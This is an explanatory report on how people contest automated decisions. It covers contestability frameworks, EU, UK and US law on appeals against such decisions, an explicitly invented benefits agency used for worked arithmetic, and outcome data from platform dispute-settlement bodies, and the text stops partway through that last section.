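# Appeals against automated decisions: how they are contested, escalated and protected from overload

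## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or shapes so heavily that the human involved adds little. Public agencies suspend benefits this way, insurers refuse medical cover, and online platforms close accounts and remove posts. Some of these decisions are wrong. A decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its decisions and get the wrong ones changed. An appeal is an affected person's request for someone to review a specific decision and reverse or alter it.

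Contestability became a named principle of AI policy in 2019, when the Australian government consulted the public on eight voluntary principles for AI. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 of the submissions in *Conceptualising Contestability* and knew of no earlier framework that made contestability a principle in its own right. The draft called for "an efficient process" whenever an algorithm affects a person. The final text, reproduced in *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2021), calls for a timely process and covers only systems with a significant impact. European data protection law gives people a legal right to contest some fully automated decisions. None of these texts explains what contesting a decision involves, and it is easily confused with several related ideas.

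### Explanation, oversight, complaint and advice

A person can be told the grounds for an automated decision without having any power to change it. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from a workshop on government AI, reports that by March 2024 twelve US states had privacy laws covering some automated profiling of consumers. Colorado's rules entitled people to a plain-language account of the logic and let them correct or delete the data behind the decision. But none of the twelve state laws gave anyone a right to challenge the decision's accuracy, so a Colorado consumer whom a company had turned down could correct her data and still have no right under that law to a new decision.

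Staff can oversee an automated system without the people it affects having any say in its decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into profiles. According to GISWatch, a yearly report on the information society, clerks questioned each jobseeker, the system scored every answer from 0 to 8, and the resulting profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. Clerks could reject the computer's profile, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme. Most lacked the time to consider a case in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their choice. Jobseekers had no right to appeal the profile.

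A complaint expresses dissatisfaction, and an organisation can acknowledge it and leave the decision unchanged. Sometimes a process called an appeal works the same way. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, and 230 of them had appealed against a platform's decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts that some of these users reported receiving no instructions, some no reply, and some a reply that resolved nothing. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they expected no answer.

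Computer scientists call advice on how to do better next time "recourse". In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a job applicant whom a screening model rejects. The firm tells her that she would have got an interview with one more internship. She can find an internship, but the rejection stands, and the advice is based on the assumption that the model was right about her. She would usually need different facts to contest the rejection. In another example, Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. He can plan for the extra year of experience. Although he cannot change his race, its effect on the outcome gives him grounds to demand that the firm revoke its decision.

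### What makes a decision wrong

An automated decision can be wrong in two senses, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) separate formally in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A lender, for example, wants to approve exactly the applicants who will repay, so the *normatively correct* decision is y, where y = 1 if the applicant will repay and y = 0 if not. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the *epistemically correct* decision is to approve when p(x), the probability of repayment given features x such as salary and existing debt, exceeds a threshold τ, which expresses how much risk the lender accepts. In practice, the lender does not know the true p and may not have the true x, so it approves when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is a model's estimate of p and x̃ is the recorded values of x.

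An applicant can contest a decision on normative or epistemic grounds. The normative ground is that the decision doesn't match the true outcome, such as whether she would have repaid a loan. A lender may apply its own rule without error and still wrongly reject someone with a poor credit record who would have repaid. To win on this ground, she needs evidence that the features left out. The epistemic ground is that the decision differs from what her true features warrant. Here she can show that her file contains a false value that changed the result, or that other equally well-supported models disagree about her.

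Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanation methods establish neither ground. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but it does not show that the model misjudged her. Huang and Grote require less. They distinguish a triggering standard, evidence good enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, evidence good enough to reverse the decision, and they define contestability by the triggering standard. The distinction matters when designing an appeals channel because the proof a person needs is often in the organisation's own files. If staff demand evidence fit for a reversal before they open a case, they will turn away people who could only have found that evidence through the review.

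### The parts of an appeal channel

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look". A good deal has to be in place before and after that look. The parts, in the order in which a person meets them, are these:

1. Notice. The organisation tells the person that it has made a decision, that software played a part, and how to challenge the result. In Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues take as a model, best practice is to warn people before an adverse decision and let them respond.
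2. Reasons. An Australian "statement of reasons" contains the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasoning. Houston's school district ended some teachers' contracts on the strength of a statistical model whose maker kept the method a trade secret. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that, without that information, they could not meaningfully challenge the outcome.
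3. Filing. The person, or someone acting for them, submits the appeal. Of the 65 Australian submissions, none described in any detail what this step should look like.
4. Intake. Staff check that the person has standing and that the decision is open to review, then retrieve the record. Landau and colleagues add a technical condition: the same inputs must still produce the same output at the time of the challenge, so the agency has to keep old versions of its system.
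5. Review. A reviewer with the power to change the decision examines it afresh. Landau and colleagues insist that the person may raise relevant factors that the software ignored. If the legal test is "medical necessity", the program's criteria cannot be the only way to meet it.
6. Escalation. The first reviewer passes the case, under a stated rule, to someone with more authority, expertise or independence, such as an ombudsman or a tribunal.
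7. Remedy. Someone puts the outcome right, with a new decision, repayment or compensation. Powers differ here. An Australian merits review, which considers whether the decision was the right one, can replace it. A court on judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful, and can at most order the original decision-maker to decide again.
8. Feedback. The results reach the people who run the software, who can then correct it.

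The earlier cases fail at different points in this list. Colorado's rules provided reasons but no way to file an appeal. The platforms in Myers West's survey accepted appeals but did not resolve them. In the Polish job centres, clerks could change a jobseeker's profile, but jobseekers could not make them review it.

### Where contestability begins

Lyons and colleagues analysed what people and organisations wrote to the Australian government and found that most saw contestation as something that happens after a decision. Some treated it as an end in itself, a basic democratic right, and others as a means to fairness or accountability. They agreed more about its role, which is to protect individuals against a more powerful decision-maker, and about its form, which they borrowed from the review of human decisions. A human reviewer would handle the case, with internal review first and then review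 by an outside body. Before this process can start, someone has to decide what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review they get. The process also has to be accessible, consistent with existing law and suited to its context.

Alfrink and colleagues (2023) start much earlier. Their framework, which they built from a systematic review of the academic literature, treats contestability as openness to human intervention over the whole life of a system, including its design. It has five features:

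- built-in safeguards, for example a second system whose disagreement sends a case to a human
- interactive controls, through which people can correct a decision or add context
- explanations
- human review and intervention requests
- tools that let affected people and outsiders scrutinise the system

Under the six practices, the organisation assesses likely harms before it builds the system, lets affected groups dispute the design, checks quality during development, checks it again after deployment, reduces risk through measures such as training, and submits to third-party oversight.

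The Australian account falls mostly within two of the five features, explanation and human review. Huang and Grote object to the wider scope. They argue that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population can differ greatly from what one person needs to challenge one decision, so a definition that covers both gives poor guidance on which to supply. Their objection seems right as a point about defining the word, but it is less persuasive as a guide to designing systems, because a reviewer can do little with a case if the system wasn't designed to keep the relevant records.

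Neither framework is based on evidence that the kind of channel it describes corrects more errors. The submissions are opinions, mostly from academics and companies, and few come from the groups most exposed to automated decisions. Alfrink and colleagues built their framework from papers, many of which propose measures that no one has validated in practice, and they left testing the framework itself to later work.

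### An invented benefits agency

Some arithmetic helps from this point on. Consider a benefits agency, which is invented, as are its figures:

| Quantity | Per month |
|---|---|
| Payments the software suspends | 10,000 |
| Suspensions that are wrong | 1,000 |
| Appeals the agency receives | 1,000 |
| Reviewer time for each appeal | 1 hour |
| Reviewer hours available | 1,250 |

A suspension is wrong if the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency's review load (the number of appeals multiplied by the time each needs) is 1,000 hours. Its review capacity (the hours available at the required depth of review) is 1,250 hours. Reviewers are therefore busy 80% of the time. Whether the remaining 250 hours are enough of a margin depends on how unevenly the appeals arrive.

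The 1,000 appeals may not come from the 1,000 people who were wrongly suspended. If all of those people appealed and nobody else did, accurate reviewers would reverse all 1,000 suspensions and correct every error. If the appeals came from a random tenth of everyone suspended, only about 100 would be justified, and about 900 wrongly suspended people would remain without money they were owed. The overturn rate, the share of reviewed appeals that end in reversal, would be 100% in the first case and about 10% in the second, even though the software made the same number of errors in both.

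### Justice for one person, faults in the system

Appeals serve to correct decisions about individuals, and they can also reveal faults in the system. Landau and colleagues identify both purposes and recommend that agencies monitor the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may be a reason to redesign or withdraw a system. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) likewise want organisations to look for patterns in challenges that could reveal a model's blind spots. They warn that individual grievances may leave systemic harm unaddressed unless someone aggregates them.

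Australia's "robo-debt" scheme shows how far the purposes can diverge. For about four years the government matched welfare records against tax returns, raised debts automatically, and pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the burden of proof lay with the state. People could appeal to the administrative appeals tribunal, and Lyons and colleagues recount that it overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, yet the scheme continued. The government conceded only after a class action that the scheme was unlawful. People who appealed could get justice, but many never contested their notices. An appeals process can even delay reform. The AI Now Institute, a research group cited by Lyons and colleagues, found that governments pointed to the existence of appeals as a reason to resist it.

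Participants in a workshop convened by Landau and colleagues observed that hearings may be poorly suited to finding systemic errors, because adjudication exists to reach and review a single decision, whereas agencies adopt automated tools to decide at scale. Lyons and colleagues assign the task of finding such errors to ombudsmen and auditors, who can look across cases for problems, such as discrimination, that may not be visible in any single case.

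In the invented agency, the two purposes also compete for staff. Suppose a faulty data match causes many of the wrong suspensions. Appellants get their payments back fastest if the reviewer reinstates each one as soon as it is clear that the payment was due, but then nobody records why the software failed, and it repeats the error next month. Tracing the cause takes more time and doesn't help the appellant. The agency could instead spend its 250 spare hours checking a random 250 of the month's 10,000 suspensions, at an hour each. It would expect to find about 25 wrong ones. That would help few people, but the sample would include people who never appeal and faults that no appeal would have revealed.

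## What does the law require an appeal channel to provide?

The laws of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each require some parts of an appeal channel and leave out others. They also differ in what triggers their protections. European and British data protection law covers decisions that software makes without a human, while the EU's rules for online platforms and the US Constitution apply according to what the decision does to the person. An organisation can therefore try to avoid the data protection rules by having an employee sign every decision, but doing so does not exempt it from the platform rules or the Constitution.

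### The European right to contest

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may let software make such a decision alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it.

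Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on an authorising law instead, a case Article 22(3) does not cover. That law must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include at least the same three rights.

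The human who intervenes acts for the organisation that made the decision. The article does not require the reviewer to be independent, or even to come from another department, and it does not expressly give the reviewer power to reverse the result. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 add that the reviewer needs the authority and the ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about her request, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. The GDPR does not put the decision on hold in the meantime, so a claimant whose payments have been suspended may go without money.

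The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

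### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks with scores predicting whether a consumer will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score can in itself be an automated decision.

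Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Software produced the score, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. A company that produces a score therefore makes an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

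The ruling places the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA, the company that holds the information. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed OQ nothing because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The ruling helps OQ less with the loan itself, since SCHUFA can correct her score but cannot grant the loan, and the bank does not have to reopen her application.

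The result also depends on evidence of how closely lenders follow the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a journal of legal commentary, notes that the Court adopted the Wiesbaden court's description of how heavily lenders rely on them. Someone who wants to use the ruling against another scoring company has to show that its clients follow its scores just as closely, and those clients hold most of the records that could prove it.

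### What a human signature does to the right

Read literally, regulators' short summaries of Article 22 would let an organisation avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, which the British regulator, the ICO, wrote for the old UK version of the article, requires "no human involvement" for the article to apply.

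The invented benefits agency could do this with little staff time. If an official spent one minute confirming each of its 10,000 monthly suspensions, the work would take about 167 hours a month. Giving each case the hour that an appeal receives would take 10,000 hours, eight times the agency's review capacity. The agency therefore has time only for a brief check of every case, which is unlikely to catch many errors. On the literal reading, that check would still remove the claimant's rights to human intervention, to contest the decision and to learn the logic behind it, leaving her worse off than if no human had been involved.

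Authorities and courts have mostly held that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. Under the 2018 guidelines, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning. Four drivers had challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that they had a real influence on the outcome or what qualified them to judge.

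Under SCHUFA, the same result can also follow from the weight that the software's output carries in practice. On this reasoning, the computer's profile in the Polish job centres would be hard to describe as mere advice, since clerks almost never rejected it. A low rate of disagreement is not conclusive, though, because careful officials would also rarely disagree with software that was nearly always right. The rate becomes informative once the software's error rate is known. In the invented agency, 1,000 of every 10,000 suspensions are wrong, so officials who reversed only 100 of the 10,000 would miss at least 900 of the errors.

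The United Kingdom put the stricter test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the ICO's older formula of "no human involvement" is no longer a safe guide. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

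In other respects the Act is more permissive than the law it replaced. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, and the stricter limits mainly protect sensitive data such as health records. But Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, the reviewer can be an employee of the same organisation, and the text does not explicitly give the reviewer power to reverse the decision. The general time limit for responding to requests is also one month, as in the EU.

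### Platforms and high-risk AI

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, applies whether a person or a program made the original decision. It covers an online platform's decision to remove or demote a post, suspend an account or stop payments to its user, as well as a refusal to act on a report of illegal content. The platform must give the affected user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means, and must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Small companies are mostly exempt.

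Under the Act, a platform may use software to help review complaints, but it may not decide them solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. If a complaint shows that the original decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it. The platform must also send a reasoned reply "without undue delay", though the Act sets no number of days. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

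Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert, without first finishing the internal process. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. It charges the user nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them. If the platform refuses to restore an account despite a ruling in the user's favour, the user still has to go to court.

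The EU's AI Act gives affected people much less. Article 86 lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision and the role an AI system played in it. This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk systems includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so it would cover the invented agency. The right applies even if an official signs the decision, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. But Article 86 does not require a reviewer, a deadline for the explanation or a new decision, so a claimant can use the explanation in an appeal only if another law gives her the right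 to appeal.

### What the Omnibus legislation changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two bills to simplify the EU's digital laws. The bill on AI was adopted on 29 June 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. It postpones the main duties for high-risk systems of the kind Article 86 covers until 2 December 2027. The same date appeared in the earlier draft summarised in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

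The bill's effect on Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the chapter that the bill delays. An organisation could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. A claimant could reply that the legislature did not change the article's own date.

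The bill that covers the GDPR has not become law. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the Commission's version would have moved Article 22 away from a general ban and made automated decisions easier to use. Member states resisted, and the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have removed this change. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept a smaller change, which concerns the contract exception. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the company would have to choose the least intrusive.

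The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin explained in late November in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Parliament's draft report largely preserves an earlier committee's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). For now, Article 22 is the same as when the Court decided SCHUFA. The bill would not amend the Digital Services Act.

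A proposed change to the right of access could harm appeals more than any of the edits to Article 22. The Uber drivers obtained evidence by using this right to request their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* summarises a study by researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, who tested the proposals against four earlier workplace cases. They concluded that employers could resist such requests by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for a dispute. The Council of the EU's May draft likewise treats a request as abusive if it is made to harm a judicial procedure or to burden public authorities. Under wording like this, a claimant who asks a benefits agency for her file because she intends to appeal might first have to argue about her motives, even though her purpose is honest.

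### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts treat a benefit that someone is legally entitled to as property, so a public agency that stops the benefit must give that person a fair procedure, whether software or an official made the decision. The clause restrains only government, so it does not require this of a private insurer or platform.

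How much procedure she is due depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a review of his written file and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards
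- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Disability benefits, by contrast, did not depend on financial need. The decision to end them rested largely on medical documents, and Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. The parties also disputed how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6% of appealed decisions or 3.3% of all decisions, and the Court declined to treat such statistics alone as a measure of fairness.

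In the invented agency, the first factor depends on what the payments are for. If claimants need them for rent and food, the case resembles *Goldberg* more than *Mathews*. The risk of error is 10%, or 1,000 people a month. A full hour of review before every suspension would take 10,000 hours, and a court might well accept that the agency cannot provide it. The agency could instead send notice with reasons first and keep paying anyone who objects until a reviewer has looked at the case. If the 1,000 people who now appeal objected at that point instead, reviews would still take 1,000 hours, and the added cost would be the payments made in the meantime. If only 100 of the objections were justified, the agency would protect those 100 people from losing money they were owed, but it would also keep paying 900 people who were not entitled until their cases were reviewed. The *Mathews* test assigns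 no weights to these quantities, so a court would still have to judge how much each one matters.

Under *Goldberg* the reviewer must be impartial, have had no part in the original decision, and give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. A successful claimant gets the benefit back. The Constitution sets no fixed deadline, and according to the *Mathews* opinion the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. Individual programmes have more exact rules. Federal rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, generally require ten days' notice before a cut and a final decision within 90 days of a hearing request. Care continues until the decision if the person requests the hearing before the cut takes effect.

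Courts applied these principles to a formula that Idaho's Medicaid programme used to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 the state cut many of the budgets and sent notices that did not explain why. It initially treated the formula as a trade secret. The recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action that came to cover about 4,000 people. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts, because a person who does not know why her budget fell cannot prepare a challenge.

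The trial court went further in 2016. It found that the records behind the formula were so poor that officials had discarded most of them, and held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. It also faulted the state for not ensuring that every participant had a suitable person to help with an appeal. A hearing officer could have raised one claimant's budget, but overturning the method took a lawsuit on behalf of all participants. The state then agreed to develop a new one.

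### Colorado and California

Due process doesn't cover decisions made by private companies, and some states have begun to fill that gap. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given people an appeal against adverse decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature first postponed the Act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law keeps a right to human review and reconsideration for Colorado consumers, who could previously correct their data but not contest the result. The right applies only as far as is commercially reasonable, and nobody has yet tested how broad that exception is.

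California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision technology in 2025. The rules don't cover public agencies, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. People can opt out of its use in decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. That reviewer must understand the system's output and consider the information the person appealing provides, and the business normally has 45 days to respond.

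The Californian rules also set the most concrete test for whether human approval is more than a formality. They exempt a technology only if a human knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In September 2026 California enacted a separate law on dismissals that employers leave to AI alone. Like Article 22, any restriction on AI-only decisions encourages employers to add a manager's signature, so its value depends on how strictly courts examine what the manager actually did.

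| Right | Trigger | Reviewer | Reasons owed | Deadline | Can the reviewer reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision by software alone | A human at the organisation | Logic and principles applied | One month, extendable by two | Implied; explicit in guidelines |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platform restricts content or an account, or rejects a report | Platform, under qualified staff | Statement of reasons and reasoned reply | No undue delay | Yes |
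| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Same decisions | Certified independent body | Outcome of the dispute | 90 days, at most 180 | No, not binding |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on listed high-risk AI | None | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | None | No |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A human at the organisation | Information about the decision | One month, extendable by two | Implied |
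| US due process | Government takes away a protected benefit | Impartial official | Notice with reasons; reasoned decision after a hearing | Varies; generally 90 days in Medicaid | Yes |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | A human, where commercially reasonable | Account of the decision and the technology's role | 30 days for the account | Yes, by reconsideration |
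| California rules, from 2027 | Significant decision without qualifying human involvement | A human, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Logic and outcome, on request | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Yes |

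## How does an appeal move from first review to a final decision?

An appeal usually starts inside the organisation that made the decision. If the reviewer there upholds the decision, the case may go up to a tribunal and then a court. A further level of review takes more of the appellant's time, so it is only worth having if the new reviewer can see, decide or order something the previous one could not.

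### One suspended payment, three levels

Whoever designs the process has to settle the same questions for each level. Suppose the invented benefits agency answers them as follows:

| | Internal review | Independent tribunal | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sends a case there | Claimant's request | Automatic if the agency upholds the suspension | Claimant's request, on a point of law |
| Standard of review | Starts afresh | Starts afresh | Accepts the facts, decides the law itself |
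| What the reviewer sees | Agency's record and anything the claimant adds | The same, plus the first reviewer's reasons and a hearing | Tribunal's record, no new evidence |
| What the reviewer can order | Reinstatement and back payment | Reinstatement and back payment | A new decision by the tribunal |
| Time limit | 30 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| Payment meanwhile | Continues | Stops, unless the tribunal orders otherwise | Stops, unless the court orders otherwise |

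The software suspends payment to a claimant called Ruth because a payroll record shows she was paid more than the limit in March. The record is accurate, but part of the money was late pay for work she did in January. On a correct reading of the benefit rules, pay counts in the month the person did the work, so Ruth was entitled to her March payment.

Ruth asks for an internal review and sends in her payslip. A reviewer who considers the case afresh asks whether she was entitled to the payment, while one who defers to the agency asks only whether the suspension was reasonable given the information the agency had. The suspension was reasonable on that information, because the payroll record did show too much income, so Ruth would lose before a deferential reviewer even if that reviewer understood the rules perfectly. A fresh review would also go wrong without the payslip, because the reviewer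 would have no reason to think any of the money was for January.

Ruth's reviewer starts afresh and reads the payslip. But the reviewer mistakenly believes that pay counts in the month when it arrives, and upholds the suspension. The agency must then send the case to the tribunal without waiting for her to ask. The tribunal finds that part of the money was for January, but it makes the same mistake about the rule, and Ruth loses again. She appeals to the court, which accepts the tribunal's findings of fact and decides for itself what the rule means. The court agrees with Ruth but cannot reinstate the payment, so it cancels the tribunal's decision and sends the case back to the tribunal, which orders the agency to pay.

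The court's deference on the facts didn't harm Ruth because the tribunal had already examined the payslip. If all three levels had deferred to the payroll record, she could have gone through the whole process without anyone deciding whether she was entitled to the money.

If each level uses its full time, the court rules after 270 days. Without any protection, Ruth would have missed nine monthly payments, and back payment comes too late if she has lost her home. Interim relief is an order that suspends a decision during a review. An agency that grants it to everyone who appeals will pay some people who turn out not to be entitled. If it grants relief only on request, judging the requests takes time, and claimants who don't know they can ask go without. The agency in the table pays automatically during the internal review, when it risks one payment per appellant. After that, when eight more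 are at stake, the tribunal and the court decide whether to grant relief.

The automatic referral to the tribunal matters most for people who, unlike Ruth, might give up after one refusal. Reviewers can also escalate a case before deciding it. If Ruth's first reviewer had noticed that the rule was unclear and referred the question to a legal specialist, the agency might have settled it months earlier for every claimant with late pay.

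### The European route for online platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, a user can start with the platform's own complaints system, a certified outside body or a court, as Bernard explains in *Oversight Board Trust Launches EU Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Service* (2024). The Act does not suspend the platform's decision during the dispute, so a removed post normally stays down.

Nearly all appeals go no further than the platforms' internal systems. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested about 165 million decisions through these systems in two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

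The platform's own reviewer may have little information to work with. The Commission's preliminary view is that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A second look at the same post can catch a careless mistake, but someone who quoted a slur to condemn it may need to explain the context. Meta, which owns both platforms, denies any breach. In a statement reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, Meta said it had changed its appeals process and was confident the process matched the law.

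Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, is one of nine certified outside bodies. Its staff first check that a dispute is within their remit, then ask the platform for the disputed content. If the platform sends it, they decide for themselves whether the platform followed its own policies, which they interpret with reference to human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, they may issue a default decision in the user's favour. When the complaint is about content the platform left up, they can review it through the user's link even if the platform sends nothing.

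Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Decisions took 65 days on average. The Centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59%. In another 7,378 cases, the platform supplied no content and the user won by default. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but the Centre did not examine whether the platform was wrong in any of them.

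The results differ by type of dispute:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| An account suspension | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

Almost three-quarters of the reviewed cases were therefore complaints that a platform had left something up. Three civil society organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of these and won 68%. They chose posts they believed broke the rules, so the 59% reflects their selection as much as the platforms' moderation. It is weak evidence about suspended users, who filed more than 5,000 eligible disputes and hardly ever got a review.

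The platforms give several reasons for withholding content. In Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, a YouTube spokesperson said that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, and that YouTube would not share any without a GDPR-compliant agreement. YouTube also pointed out that creators can use its own appeals system. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first cases, which suggests that a contract could resolve its privacy objection. The same objection does not explain why Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension cases, because Meta already shared content in other disputes. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*, the Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, says that platforms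 often cite "operational limitations". Sometimes they tell the Centre that they cannot find the post that led to a suspension.

YouTube has a point about internal appeals. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions through their own systems, and no outside body could handle anywhere near that many. But the internal system is no help to a suspended user who has already lost an appeal there. And if the platform really cannot find the post, it is hard to see how its own reviewer could have checked the suspension properly.

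### What a non-binding decision is worth

Some platforms follow the outside bodies' non-binding decisions far more often than others, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, in which Eder, Russo and colleagues compare reports from five of the certified bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of the five, User Rights in Berlin, which tracks what platforms do after its decisions. The content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases.

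Those figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. People who complained got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

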